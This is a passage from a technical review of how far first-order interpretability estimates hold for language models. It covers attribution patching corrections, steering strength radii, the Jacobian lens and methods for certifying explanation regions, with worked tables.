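The same calculation gives a correction, ½δᵀHδ, which leaves only the cubic term of the error when added to the estimate. If the step is too long for this correction to be enough, Zhang and Wang divide it into K equal parts and recompute the gradient and curvature at the start of each. Each part leaves a cubic error 1/K³ as large as before, so the bound on the total error over all K parts is K² times smaller, or 25 times smaller with five parts.

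The score is better at ruling out large errors than at identifying them. Zhang and Wang tested it on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3. This flagged 40% of all components, including 89% of those whose relative error exceeded 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. It follows that about 16% of all components had a relative error above 50%, compared with only about 3% of the unflagged ones.

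Most of the score's mistakes were on components with very short steps or very small effects. But the threshold of 0.3 doesn't transfer well. In another test on Pythia-410M, it flagged only 7% of components, and correcting those lowered the median error by just 10%.

### The correction on three tasks

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters, using three tasks. In the names task, the model completes sentences like Nanda's. In the facts task, it recalls a fact. In the years task, it completes a sentence about a war by giving an end date later than the start date. The output is the log-probability of the correct next token.

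Their main measure averages the absolute errors of the estimates for the five heads with the largest true effects, then divides by the range of the true effects over all heads. This differs from the relative error used so far. If the effects span a range of 2, a head with a true effect of 1 and an estimate of 0.8 has an error of 10% on this measure but a relative error of 25%.

| Task and model | Attribution patching | One correction | Five-part correction | Integrated gradients, 10 points |
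|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Names, Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Names, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Names, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5% | 9.1% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Names, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 63.9% |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6% | 35.8% | 32.1% | 32.0% |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
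| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |
| Years, GPT-2 | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% | 33.0% |
| Years, Pythia-410M | 35.7% | 25.6% | 21.5% | 24.6% |
| Years, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% | not run |

For names, a single correction lowered the error by 34% to 62% in every model except Pythia-410M. For facts, it lowered the error by only 4% to 17%. Zhang and Wang's text gives larger reductions for attention heads, 72% to 90%, but those figures match their medians over all heads, not over the five most important ones.

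In Pythia-410M, one correction raised the error on names from 22% to 47%. The step is so long that the curvature at its start is a poor predictor of the rest of the path, and the quadratic term overshoots, as the cubic term did for the logistic function at a step of 4. Dividing the Pythia-410M step into five parts brought the error down to 18%, only slightly better than the 22% with no correction.

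The remaining 18% is odd, because integrated gradients applied to one head at a time gives the exact change in output with enough points, and so does the correction with enough parts. But on names in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On facts, it agreed with the five-part correction to within half a percentage point, but both missed the measured effects by 32% to 64%.

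Two different numerical methods would be unlikely to agree so closely if both used too few points. More likely, the gradient calculation and the replacement experiment measured slightly different things. If so, much of the error in the table is unrelated to the length of the step. The five-part correction removes 4 to 21 percentage points of error, which is a safer estimate of the part that curvature causes.

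### Why the table is no test of distance

The table does not establish that the facts task involves longer steps than the names task, because the tasks also differ in how the researchers corrupted the prompts. For names, they swapped one name for another, which gives an equally sensible sentence. For facts and years, they replaced one token with a random token, which usually gives nonsense. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, treat the corruption method as a choice that itself needs study, and note that researchers had reached little consensus on it.

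The error depends on the type of replacement even when the task stays the same. For names in GPT-2, Zhang and Wang found a median error over all heads of 4.9% when they used activations from another prompt and 13.2% when they used zeros. In Pythia-410M, the error was larger with activations from another prompt (13.3%) than with zeros (9.4%).

Comparing step lengths across models doesn't show how the error grows with distance either, because activations have different scales in different models. In the experiments on the cubic term, the median step was 4.8 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.7 in GPT-2, yet the two models had similar errors on names. A clean test would keep the model, prompt and component fixed and move the activation by increasing fractions of the step, as Syed, Rager and Conmy did for their one outlying connection.

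### Ranking the heads

Many analysts only want to know which heads to look at. Over all heads, Zhang and Wang measured Kendall rank correlations between estimated and true effects ranging from 0.35 for names in Pythia-410M to 0.72 for facts in Gemma-2-2B. A correlation of 0.35 means that the estimates put two randomly chosen heads in the right order about 68% of the time, and 0.72 means 86%. Estimates can rank heads well and still get the sizes of their effects wrong. The ranking was most accurate for facts in Gemma-2-2B, but the error for the five most important heads in that case was 52%.

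The correction hardly changed the overall order, raising the correlation by at most 0.015. It helped mainly near the cut-off for including heads. For names in GPT-2, attribution patching found 19 of the 20 most important heads, and the corrected estimates found all 20.

Head 11 in layer 4 is one of the heads that moved up. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. The correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score is 1.32, well above the threshold of 0.3, so an analyst would have known to check it. But the score implies an error of 132% of the attribution patching estimate, and the actual error is 340%. Curvature at the reference input accounts for only about two-fifths of the effect that attribution patching misses.

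Other corrections change the gradient itself. GIM alters how gradients pass backwards through the softmax in attention, and RelP replaces gradients with the propagation rules of a method like LRP. On a typical head in Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang measured an error of 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP*, 2.6% for GIM and 1.0% for their own correction. They wrote their own version of AtP*, and their description of GradDrop doesn't match the original. But on the five most important heads, GIM was significantly worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 comparisons. For names in GPT-2, GIM's error was 55% and attribution patching's was 18%. GIM is meant to find circuits, the sets of connections behind a behaviour, so poor estimates for single heads may matter less. Zhang and Wang left RelP out of the comparison because it scores different units.

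### When an exact measurement is cheaper

Patching one component takes one run of the model and leaves no error. Correcting its first-order estimate with a Hessian-vector product takes a run and two backward passes, and still leaves the error from the cubic term. The correction therefore saves computation only if one product covers many components. Zhang and Wang combine all the components' steps in a single product and read off each component's share. But that share includes interactions with the other components' steps, which are absent when one component is patched alone.

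Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed the alternatives on single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer. Correcting 256 neurons one at a time with Hessian-vector products took 18.7 seconds per layer. Their new method, which makes 256 exact measurements, took 1.3 to 2.7 seconds. On Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements.

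### Errors that repeat

The new method, Guided-AP, uses exact measurements to correct the estimates for unmeasured components. This works because many of the errors on a single prompt have the same sign, and a given component's errors tend to recur from one prompt to the next.

For a single prompt, Zhang and colleagues use 64 of the 256 measurements on a representative sample of neurons. They take the median error in the sample and add it to the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. They use the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates. Compared with using the same computing time to measure only the neurons with the largest estimates, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B and by 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B.

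The sample has to be representative. Taking the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead nearly doubled the average error on two of the three tasks in Gemma-2-9B. Neurons with large estimated effects evidently have different errors from typical neurons.

For single neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the absolute errors of plain attribution patching added up to only 1.4% to 1.8% of the absolute effects, so there was little error to remove. The errors also only tended to share a sign. In about half of the cases, at least three-quarters of them had the same sign.

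Rounding error may account for part of the pattern. Every measured effect is a difference from the same unpatched run, so a rounding error in that run's result shifts all the effects in the same direction. Recomputing the model's final step at higher precision and scoring the same estimates against the new values reduced the improvement on names in Gemma-2-9B from 17% to 10%. The improvement on facts fell only from 26% to 23%, so rounding cannot explain the whole pattern.

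More seriously, averaging a component's estimated effect over prompts, which analysts often do to cancel errors, doesn't cancel an error that recurs with the same sign, however many prompts they add. Zhang and colleagues compared attention heads' errors on two halves of a set of 50 prompts in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and found correlations from 0.57 to 0.81.

An analyst can also learn a recurring error and correct for it. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements on the 50 prompts, averaged the errors for each measured head and added the result to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On facts, this cut the error of the average effects by 75% in one model and 79% in the other, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. Using the same 1,600 measurements directly as the average effects gave at least 5.8 times as much error, because the errors of the estimates vary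 less than the effects.

The correction failed on other tasks. On the names task, it made no clear difference in Qwen3-8B and raised the error by 52% in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues measured each head on the prompts where its estimate was largest, and its error on those prompts may differ from its error on a typical prompt. Choosing the prompts for each head at random would avoid this bias, but more of the measurements would be of small effects.

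## Pushing activations further: steering and averaged linear maps

In activation patching, the two prompts determine the length of the step, but in steering, researchers choose it. They find a direction in a model's activations that seems to represent a trait, such as politeness or a tendency to refuse harmful requests, and push the activations along it while the model writes its answer. A longer step is supposed to produce more of the trait.

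### What happens as the push grows

Steering replaces the residual stream h at some layer with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and α is the strength. A common way to find v is to run the model on prompts that show a trait and prompts that don't, then subtract the second group's average activation from the first's. The length of the step is α times the length of v.

Under the first-order approximation, doubling α doubles the effect. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that this can fail even if every logit is a linear function of α. In the simplified language model it analyses, most tokens' probabilities rise and then fall as α increases.

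The softmax causes this. The slope of a token's log-probability is the slope of its logit minus the average logit slope over all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Steering shifts probability towards the tokens whose logits rise fastest, so the average rises until it exceeds every slope except the largest.

Suppose three tokens start with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and each unit of strength raises their logits by 0, 2 and 3. The table shows what happens to the second and third tokens.

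| Strength | Second token, predicted | Second token, true | Third token, predicted | Third token, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 38% | 4% | 11% |
| 2 | 41% | 50% | 7% | 41% |
| 3 | 57% | 31% | 9% | 69% |
| 4 | 73% | 14% | 12% | 86% |

At a steering strength of 4, the gradient predicts the wrong top output, even though everything before the softmax is linear. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that their predictions held in tests on eleven language models.

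### A radius from three derivatives

In July 2026, a LessWrong post, *A direction can be interpretable, causal, and predictive*, proposed a limit on how far a steering vector can be pushed before the linear description fails. It starts by expanding the model's loss along the steering direction:

L(α) ≈ L(0) + c₁α + c₂α²/2 + c₃α³/6

Here c₁ is the slope, c₂ the curvature and c₃ the third derivative, all at α = 0. The analyst chooses a tolerance τ and finds the strength at which the quadratic and cubic terms together reach a fraction τ of the linear term. Dividing both sides by α gives

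|c₃|α²/6 + |c₂|α/2 = τ|c₁|

and the positive solution is the radius:

α* = 3(√(c₂² + 8τ|c₁c₃|/3) − |c₂|) / (2|c₃|)

If c₃ is zero, the equation gives 2τ|c₁|/|c₂|, the two-term radius for smooth models. Including the third derivative prevents an infinite radius where the curvature is zero, as it is for the logistic function at a logit of 0.

The post describes the radius as conservative because it adds the sizes of the two correction terms even when they have opposite signs and partly cancel. But the radius can also be too large, because it leaves out the fourth and later terms. For example, suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and each unit of strength raises the target token's logit by exactly 1 relative to the other's. The output is the loss for the target token, and the tolerance is 50%, the post's default.

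| Target's starting probability | Radius from the formula | True radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 33.4 | 12.0 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 99.75% | 0.8 | 1.6 |

When the target is unlikely, the loss falls in almost a straight line until the two tokens are about equally likely, then flattens. That bend is 6 units from the starting point, and the derivatives at the start give almost no indication of it. This case matters for steering, which often aims to make an unlikely response likely.

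### The test on eight models

The author tested the formula on eight models from the Qwen2.5, Gemma 2, Pythia and Mamba families, with 130 million to 3 billion parameters. The test used 120 inputs per model and seven methods of finding directions, with random directions for comparison. For each direction and input, the author compared the formula's radius with the largest strength at which the measured effect was still close to linear. They correlated at 0.49 to 0.80, depending on the model.

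The author calls a strength of 1 the usual choice in steering papers. At that strength, the linear description failed on 92% of inputs in the median combination of model, layer and method, with failure rates ranging from 52% to 100% across the 43 combinations. The post reports that attribution patching at this strength captured only 23% to 47% of the true effect, which fits the large errors that Zhang and Wang found for the residual stream.

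These figures come from a single author's post, and there are several reasons to read them cautiously:

- A correlation shows whether the formula ranks cases correctly. It would be the same if every predicted radius were ten times too long.
- The derivatives beyond the slope may add little. Using all three gave a clearly better fit than the slope alone only for Gemma, and the author had too few samples to tell for Pythia and Mamba.
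- A strength of 1 is a different distance for each steering vector, because the vectors can have different lengths. Some direction-finding methods stayed within the radius much more often than others, and the author doesn't know why. Differences in length could be part of the explanation.
- The output is the loss, which includes the softmax. In the last row of the table, the linear description fails after a change of only 1.6 in the log-odds, although the logits are perfectly linear.

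The last point makes the 92% less surprising, because a push strong enough to change a confident model's answer has to move the log-odds by much more than 1.6.

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) give a more favourable account of linearity in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. They write the effect on the logits of adding a steering vector v at strength α as αJv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix with one gradient for each output. They call the nonlinear remainder "empirically negligible" at small strengths. In their main experiments, adding random perpendicular vectors to a steering vector hardly changed how classifiers scored the model's text at strengths up to 3.

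However, this experiment compares two steered outputs with each other, not with αJv. A random direction in thousands of dimensions usually has little effect, whether or not the model is linear. The result therefore doesn't contradict the 92% figure, which comes from comparing the loss with a linear prediction.

### When the radius was the wrong strength to use

Staying within the radius didn't always make steering work better. The formula was tested on SAEBench-Unlearning, a benchmark where a model must lose specific dangerous knowledge while keeping its general abilities. The standard method pushes along ten directions with one fixed strength. In this test, the computed radius replaced that strength, at several tolerances.

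The standard method removed the knowledge and kept general ability above the required minimum. At every tolerance, the author's version removed less of the knowledge and pushed general ability below the minimum. The strength that worked was between 3.1 and 53.7 times the radius, depending on the tolerance.

Unlearning requires a large change in behaviour, so it makes sense that the best strength lies outside the range where effects are proportional to strength. It is harder to explain why shorter pushes did more damage to general ability. The two versions may have differed in more than average strength, since the radius varies from input to input.

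The formula did better in a test that steered a chat model towards evil, sycophancy and hallucination. A language model judge chose the adaptive strength over the strongest fixed push for both effect and coherence on 37 of 45 prompts. With two other judges, the count fell to 29 and 21. The strongest fixed push is also easy to beat on coherence.

### Linear layers in a nonlinear network

*Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (Skifstad, Yang and Chou, 2026) argues that language model layers are close to linear. It treats each layer as a function from the last token's activation to that token's activation one layer later, and compares the layer's Jacobians at different inputs.

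For each layer of Gemma-2-2B, 50 Jacobians were computed and the similarity of each pair was scored from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, the scores reached about 0.8 in the early and late layers and were lower in the middle. For prompts about a single concept, the scores were more even across layers, at around 0.5 in the middle. Random matrices provided a baseline for chance similarity.

A high score is weaker evidence of linearity than it seems, because the score compares only the output directions that each Jacobian amplifies most. It doesn't depend on which input directions produce them, or on sign or overall scale. A Jacobian and its negative would score 1, even though they predict opposite changes in the output.

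A layer can also look linear because of its skip connection, since copying the input is exactly linear. Suppose a steering step changes the update that the layer adds to this copy by a tenth of the step's length, and the Jacobian predicts only half of that change. The prediction for the layer's output is then off by 5% of the step's length, even though it misses half of the change in the update.

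Skifstad and colleagues also bound the error of each layer's linear prediction. If δz is the deviation from the activation at which they took the Jacobian, the error is at most ½L‖δz‖², where L limits how fast the layer's Jacobian changes. This is the same quadratic law that holds for smooth models. They then multiply each layer's error by the largest factor by which the later layers can amplify it, and add the results.

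In a test on Gemma-2-2B, the accumulated error stayed below the bound at every layer. But L was estimated as the largest value in a sample of similar runs, so the bound was expected to hold. Any smooth function also satisfies such a bound for some L, so only a small L would show that a layer is nearly linear.

A network may not be nearly linear even if every layer is. If each of 20 layers responds 3% more strongly than its Jacobian predicts, the errors compound and the final effect is 81% larger than predicted.

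The method of Skifstad and colleagues avoids much of this build-up through feedback. At each layer, a controller measures how far the activation is from its target and corrects the difference. If the controller halves the deviation at every layer and each layer adds a new error of size e, the total never exceeds 2e. A rough Jacobian is therefore good enough for the controller. The LessWrong post tests a single push with no later correction, so errors can build up more.

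The two studies also measure different outputs. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, split the curvature of the loss along steering directions into two parts. For a single input and α = 1, the Hessian is

JᵀSJ + Σⱼ (∂L/∂zⱼ) ∇²zⱼ

where the zⱼ are the logits, J is their Jacobian with respect to the activation, and S = diag(p) − ppᵀ is the softmax curvature from Singla and colleagues' formula. The first part remains even if every later layer is exactly linear. Only the second part depends on how the layers bend. So both studies can be right: the layers can be nearly linear while the loss curves sharply.

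The curvature also varies with direction. In 36 combinations of model, task and layer, Azizi and colleagues found that the largest estimated curvature was 50 to 3,727 times the smallest. For two directions with equal slopes, the two-term radius would differ by the same factor. So no single strength can be within the radius for every steering vector.

### Three maps called linear

Researchers use "linear" for several properties of a model. For example, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, asks whether a single direction can represent a behaviour, which is separate from how far a gradient-based approximation stays accurate. Even linear maps computed from a network's derivatives come in three kinds, which are used to answer different questions.

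Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, computes what he calls a detached Jacobian, a matrix that reproduces a language model's output when multiplied by the model's input. He runs the model normally, but when taking the gradient he holds the normalisation scaling factors, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each activation function constant, so the remaining computation is linear. At the input where he computed it, the detached Jacobian reproduced the output with a relative error of about one in a million.

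For the activation function x/(1 + e^(−x)), freezing the factor 1/(1 + e^(−x)) at x = 2 gives a slope of 0.88, while the ordinary gradient is 1.09. A third option is to average the gradient over many inputs, which gives 0.5 if the inputs are spread symmetrically around zero.

| Slope used | Output at 2 | Change from 2 to 2.1 | Change from 2 to −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached, 0.88 | 1.76 | 0.088 | −3.52 |
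| Gradient at 2, 1.09 | 2.18 | 0.109 | −4.36 |
| Average gradient, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.050 | −2.00 |
| True value | 1.76 | 0.109 | −2.00 |

Each slope gives the right answer in one column. The average is exact for the long step only because this function and the inputs are symmetric. The detached slope reproduces the output but mispredicts even the smallest change, so its reliable radius at a 10% tolerance is zero. In a ReLU network without biases, the detached and ordinary Jacobians are the same, and both are exact throughout a linear region.

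Reproducing one output is a weak test, because infinitely many matrices turn a given input into a given output. The detached Jacobian is more informative than most of them because it follows the model's own computation. But Golden warns that it will be "extremely different" a short distance away. He argues that this matters less for language models, whose inputs are always whole tokens. That is reasonable for describing one prompt, but it doesn't help an analyst who wants to know what would happen if a word were different.

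### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's Jacobian lens uses an average. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to list the words that an activation tends to make a model say, now or later. For each layer, they take the Jacobian of the final residual stream with respect to the residual stream at that layer. They average it over three things:

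- the position of the activation in the text
- that position and every later one, where the effect might appear
- 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each

The result is one matrix per layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by its layer's matrix and then apply the model's final step, which turns the last residual stream into a score for every token. The top-scoring tokens are the readout. The older logit lens applies the final step directly to the activation, as if the matrix were the identity.

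Averaging removes effects that depend on context. If an activation raises the logit of "yes" by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero. Gurnee and colleagues want this, because they are looking for an activation's general tendency rather than its use in one prompt. But an activation may still affect a word that is absent from the readout.

The lens also goes beyond small steps, because it multiplies the whole activation by an average slope, which may not be accurate at any particular input. The evidence for it therefore has to come from experiments on the readouts, and Gurnee and colleagues ran several kinds on Anthropic's Claude models.

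The first experiments tested whether the Jacobian lens finds steps that a model computes but doesn't write down. In one example, the model copied an unrelated sentence while silently working out 3² − 2. The readout showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later layers. On six sets of prompts with known intermediate steps, the Jacobian lens found those steps more reliably than the logit lens or the tuned lens (a linear map trained to predict the model's output). Its advantage over the logit lens was modest on two sets and large on the other four.

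They then changed the activations. When the model had silently chosen soccer, swapping the lens's "soccer" direction with its "rugby" direction made the model answer "rugby". They also split ordinary concept vectors into a part built from a few lens directions and a remainder, and rescaled both to the same length so that the comparison was fair. Swapping the lens part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, although the lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the original vector's variance.

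These experiments support the directions the lens gives, but they also show that it doesn't reliably indicate how far to move along them. Swaps changed the answer as intended in 42 of 48 cases for questions about countries, but never for questions about numbers. Where a swap failed, doubling its strength often produced the intended answer, so in those cases the original step was in the right direction but too short.

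The comparison with the tuned lens helps show why the researchers averaged gradients. If activations followed a normal distribution and nothing else affected the output, averaging gradients and fitting outputs would give the same map, as they do for SmoothGrad and C-LIME. In practice, a map fitted to outputs also picks up correlations, so it can predict the final answer from clues in early layers before the model has computed it. This is why the tuned lens often skipped the intermediate steps.

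The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears as the fragment "black". In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise, and some later readouts make no sense either.

### The test on GPT-2

An independent researcher tried the Jacobian lens on two small, older models and concluded that it doesn't work there. The researcher compared it with the logit lens by how highly each ranked the token that the model itself predicted next. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium, and the two virtually tied at the remaining layer. It also gave much lower probabilities to the words in the next five positions. The researcher had used only 30 passages to compute the average, but using 150 made almost no difference.

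The next-token result is consistent with the original claims. Gurnee and colleagues also found that, on Claude, their lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, and that it was worse than the logit lens for most of the network. They built it to find what a model is working on, which often differs from the next word. The result for later words is closer to the lens's purpose, but a model can have a general tendency to say a word without that tendency predicting which words come next in a particular text. The GPT-2 test didn't look for intermediate steps or change any activations, so it doesn't weaken the main evidence.

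A few unusual positions can dominate an averaged gradient. This evidently happened in GPT-2 Small's early layers, where leaving out the first 32 tokens of each passage improved the lens's typical rank from about 8,300 to about 400. Gurnee and colleagues also note that some Jacobians are far larger than others, although leaving out early positions made no meaningful difference in their tests.

Another group reproduced several of the original results on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger open model, using only 25 prompts. The lens may therefore need a more capable model than GPT-2, but the tests on the two models measured different things, so comparing them doesn't show whether size explains the different results.

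## Finding how far a particular explanation holds

The errors measured so far vary so much between models, layers and tasks that an analyst can't use them to predict how far a new explanation holds. The analyst has to test it, and the available tests range from a handful of model runs to proofs computed from the weights. If only one step matters and the analyst can run the model at the end of that step, that run gives the true change and makes the gradient unnecessary. Testing how far an explanation holds is useful when people will apply it to many steps.

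### The error curve

The test that takes the least compute is to run the model at several points along the step, subtract the first-order prediction from each output, and plot the size of the remainder against the distance on logarithmic axes. If the remainder grows as a power of the distance, the plot is a straight line whose slope is that power, called the growth exponent.

For example, suppose a model has 3,072 features and outputs 1 − e^(−s), where s is a weighted sum of the features that equals zero at the reference input. If the weight vector has length one, the gradient predicts that a step of length r in its direction raises the output by r.

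| Step | Predicted change | True change | Size of remainder | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0952 | 0.0048 | 4.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1813 | 0.0187 | 9.4% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.3297 | 0.0703 | 17.6% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5507 | 0.2493 | 31.2% |
| 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.7981 | 0.8019 | 50.1% |

The remainder grows by a factor of 3.87 when the step doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, so the exponent is log₂ 3.87, or 1.95. From 0.8 to 1.6 the exponent is only 1.69, because the output is levelling off. The relative error passes 10% just after a step of 0.2, and interpolating on the logarithmic axes gives a reliable radius of 0.21.

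It's best to have error measurements both above and below the tolerance. Extrapolating from the shortest step with an exponent of 2 gives nearly the right radius for a 10% tolerance, but for a 50% tolerance it gives 1.03 instead of the true 1.59.

The exponent also helps to diagnose the cause of the error:

| Growth exponent | Usual cause |
|---|---|
| 3 | The output has no curvature along the step at the reference input |
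| 2 | The output curves, or a ReLU network's kinks all bend it the same way |
| 1.5 | A ReLU network's kinks bend the output up and down at random |
| 1, at long steps | The output has levelled off |
| 1, at the shortest steps | The slopes are not the true gradient, because of a software error or because the method holds part of the network constant |

Rounding limits how short the steps can be. Many language models compute in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which the possible values around 20 are 0.125 apart. The analyst can't measure a remainder smaller than that in a logit near 20 without rerunning the model at higher precision.

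The test has to follow the direction the explanation is about. In the example, a random step of length 1.6 typically changes s by only 0.029, because there are 3,072 directions it could take. Its relative error is about 1.4% instead of 50%, and tests on random steps would put the 10% radius at about 12, more than fifty times too large. Random steps can also underestimate the radius. In the earlier example with equal curvature in all 3,072 directions, the 10% radius is 31 along the gradient but only 0.55 in a typical random direction. Searching for the worst direction, as Qin and colleagues do to measure γ, can be far too strict for an explanation that concerns a single direction.

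An error curve describes one direction from one input, and it doesn't show what the output does between the tested points. In a ReLU network, ExactLine can fill in the rest by finding every point on the line where the slope changes. In a smooth model, Zhang and Wang's reliability score uses the curvature at the reference input to estimate the error at short distances, but finding the error further out requires running the model at more points.

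### Reducing the curve to one number

Reporting a curve for each of hundreds of explanations is awkward. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) propose a single number for each step. For models of tabular data, they recommend replacing the gradient with the forward marginal effect, the true change in output for a chosen step. In one of their examples, the gradient's error for a step of one unit is almost as large as the true change.

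The true change for a whole step doesn't show whether half the step would have half the effect. Their non-linearity measure (NLM) compares the model with the secant, the straight line between the outputs at the two ends:

NLM = 1 − ∫₀¹ [f(x + tδ) − s(t)]² dt / ∫₀¹ [f(x + tδ) − f̄]² dt

Here s(t) is the secant and f̄ is the average output along the step. A value of 1 means the output changes in a straight line. A value of 0 means the secant describes the output no better than f̄ does, and a negative value means the secant does worse. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest searching for the largest step that keeps the measure above a chosen level, such as 0.9. The R package *fmeffects* (2023) computes the measure.

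The gradient can be inaccurate even when the NLM is high, because the NLM formula uses the secant, which depends on the output at the far end. In the example above, the NLM is 0.90 for a step of 1.0, but the gradient's relative error is 37%. If we replace the secant in the formula with the first-order approximation, the value falls to 0.09.

Averaging the measure can also hide failures. In a model of Boston house prices, Scholbeck and colleagues found a group of 113 districts where adding a room to the average home raised the predicted price by $6,790 on average. The NLM averaged 0.93, which suggests a nearly linear effect, but its standard deviation was 36% of that average. Since no value can exceed 1, a spread that large means at least one district had a value of about −0.5 or lower.

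Infidelity summarises many steps at once. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define it for a list of slopes Φ as

INFD = E[(I·Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

where I is a random amount to subtract from the input. When Φ is the gradient, the expression inside the square is the remainder for the step −I, so the infidelity of a gradient is its mean squared remainder over the chosen steps.

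Over longer steps, other slopes can have lower infidelity than the gradient. On MNIST digits, with steps that ended near a fixed baseline, infidelity was 4.12 for the gradient, 2.75 for integrated gradients, 1.84 for SmoothGrad, and 0.51 for slopes fitted to those same steps.

Doubling every output quadruples the infidelity. Infidelity also depends heavily on the mix of step lengths. If half the steps in our example have length 0.1 and half have length 1.6, the infidelity is 0.32, and almost all of it comes from the long steps. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) therefore treats the distribution of steps as part of the criterion.

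The measure is most informative when the steps match the question. Yeh and colleagues used images that combined a picture with its caption, and trained one classifier to rely on the picture and another to rely on the caption. They then asked 16 people to tell from explanations which half each classifier used. They defined the steps as removing one half or the other. People were right 88% of the time with the explanation that minimised infidelity, and 47% to 53% with three gradient-based explanations, about as good as guessing.

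### Certifying a region by sampling

Other methods look for a whole region in which an explanation holds. Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, define the fidelity of an explanation e at an input x as 1 − |f(x) − e(x)|. They look for the largest w such that fidelity stays above a threshold θ everywhere in a box of half-width w centered on the reference input.

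Their search needs only the model's outputs:

1. Choose a half-width and sample up to Q points from the box.
2. If every point passes, try a larger box, doubling the width unless a larger box has already failed.
3. If any point fails, try a width closer to the last one that passed.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the largest box that passed.

The simplest version samples uniformly. Two others sample in clusters, and the more adaptive one concentrates on clusters where fidelity is already low.

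The guarantee concerns the lowest fidelity in the box. With uniform sampling, the search finds a point within ε of the lowest value with probability at least

1 − exp(−QF)

where F is the fraction of the box with fidelity that low. If F is one in a thousand, 10,000 samples make the probability almost 1. If F is one in a million, they guarantee only 1%. The analyst doesn't know F, and Dhurandhar and colleagues estimate it from the samples themselves. That estimate can't reveal a small pocket of failures that every sample missed.

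Such pockets are likely in high dimensions. In one test, the model had a slope of 1 in each of d features near the reference input, and the explanation had a slope of 0.75. With a threshold of 0.75, the correct half-width is 1/d, because the errors add up when all the features change together. With 10,000 features and 100 samples, the three versions reported half-widths of 0.000066 to 0.000078, close to the correct 0.0001.

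Random sampling alone doesn't explain this accuracy. In a box ten times too wide, the sum of 10,000 random changes has a standard deviation of 0.06, but the sum has to reach 1 before the explanation fails, so almost no random sample would show that the box is too wide. The accuracy may depend on another part of the set-up, such as the width at which the search began.

Dhurandhar and colleagues tested explanations of image classifiers and tabular models on real data, with a fidelity threshold of 0.75. LIME usually had larger regions than SHAP. SHAP typically matches the model exactly at the reference input but becomes inaccurate sooner, whereas LIME is less accurate there but stays accurate further away. In a credit dataset, LIME's fidelity at one applicant's own data was 0.87. For another applicant it was below 0.75, so LIME had no region, although SHAP did.

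Explanations for applicants inside a certified region had an average rank correlation of 0.74 with the certified explanation, compared with 0.61 for applicants outside it. The boundary is therefore somewhat informative, but explanations don't change abruptly there.

A threshold of 0.75 is lenient for a probability because it allows errors of up to 25 percentage points. Where the true probability changes by less than that, an explanation that predicts no change would pass.

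Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, let the box have a different range for each feature. They also accept a few failures inside it, requiring the explanation to hold in, say, 99% of the box's volume with 99% confidence. Checking 459 random points is enough to test one box, because if the explanation held in less than 99% of it, all the points would pass less than 1% of the time. Since the search tests many boxes, it uses stricter tests whose chances of error add up to 1%.

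The search for a large box starts with one feature at a time, holding the others at their reference values. It then merges the features into larger groups, searching only within the ranges that worked for the smaller groups. This can miss a larger box, but the statistical test still applies to the box it returns.

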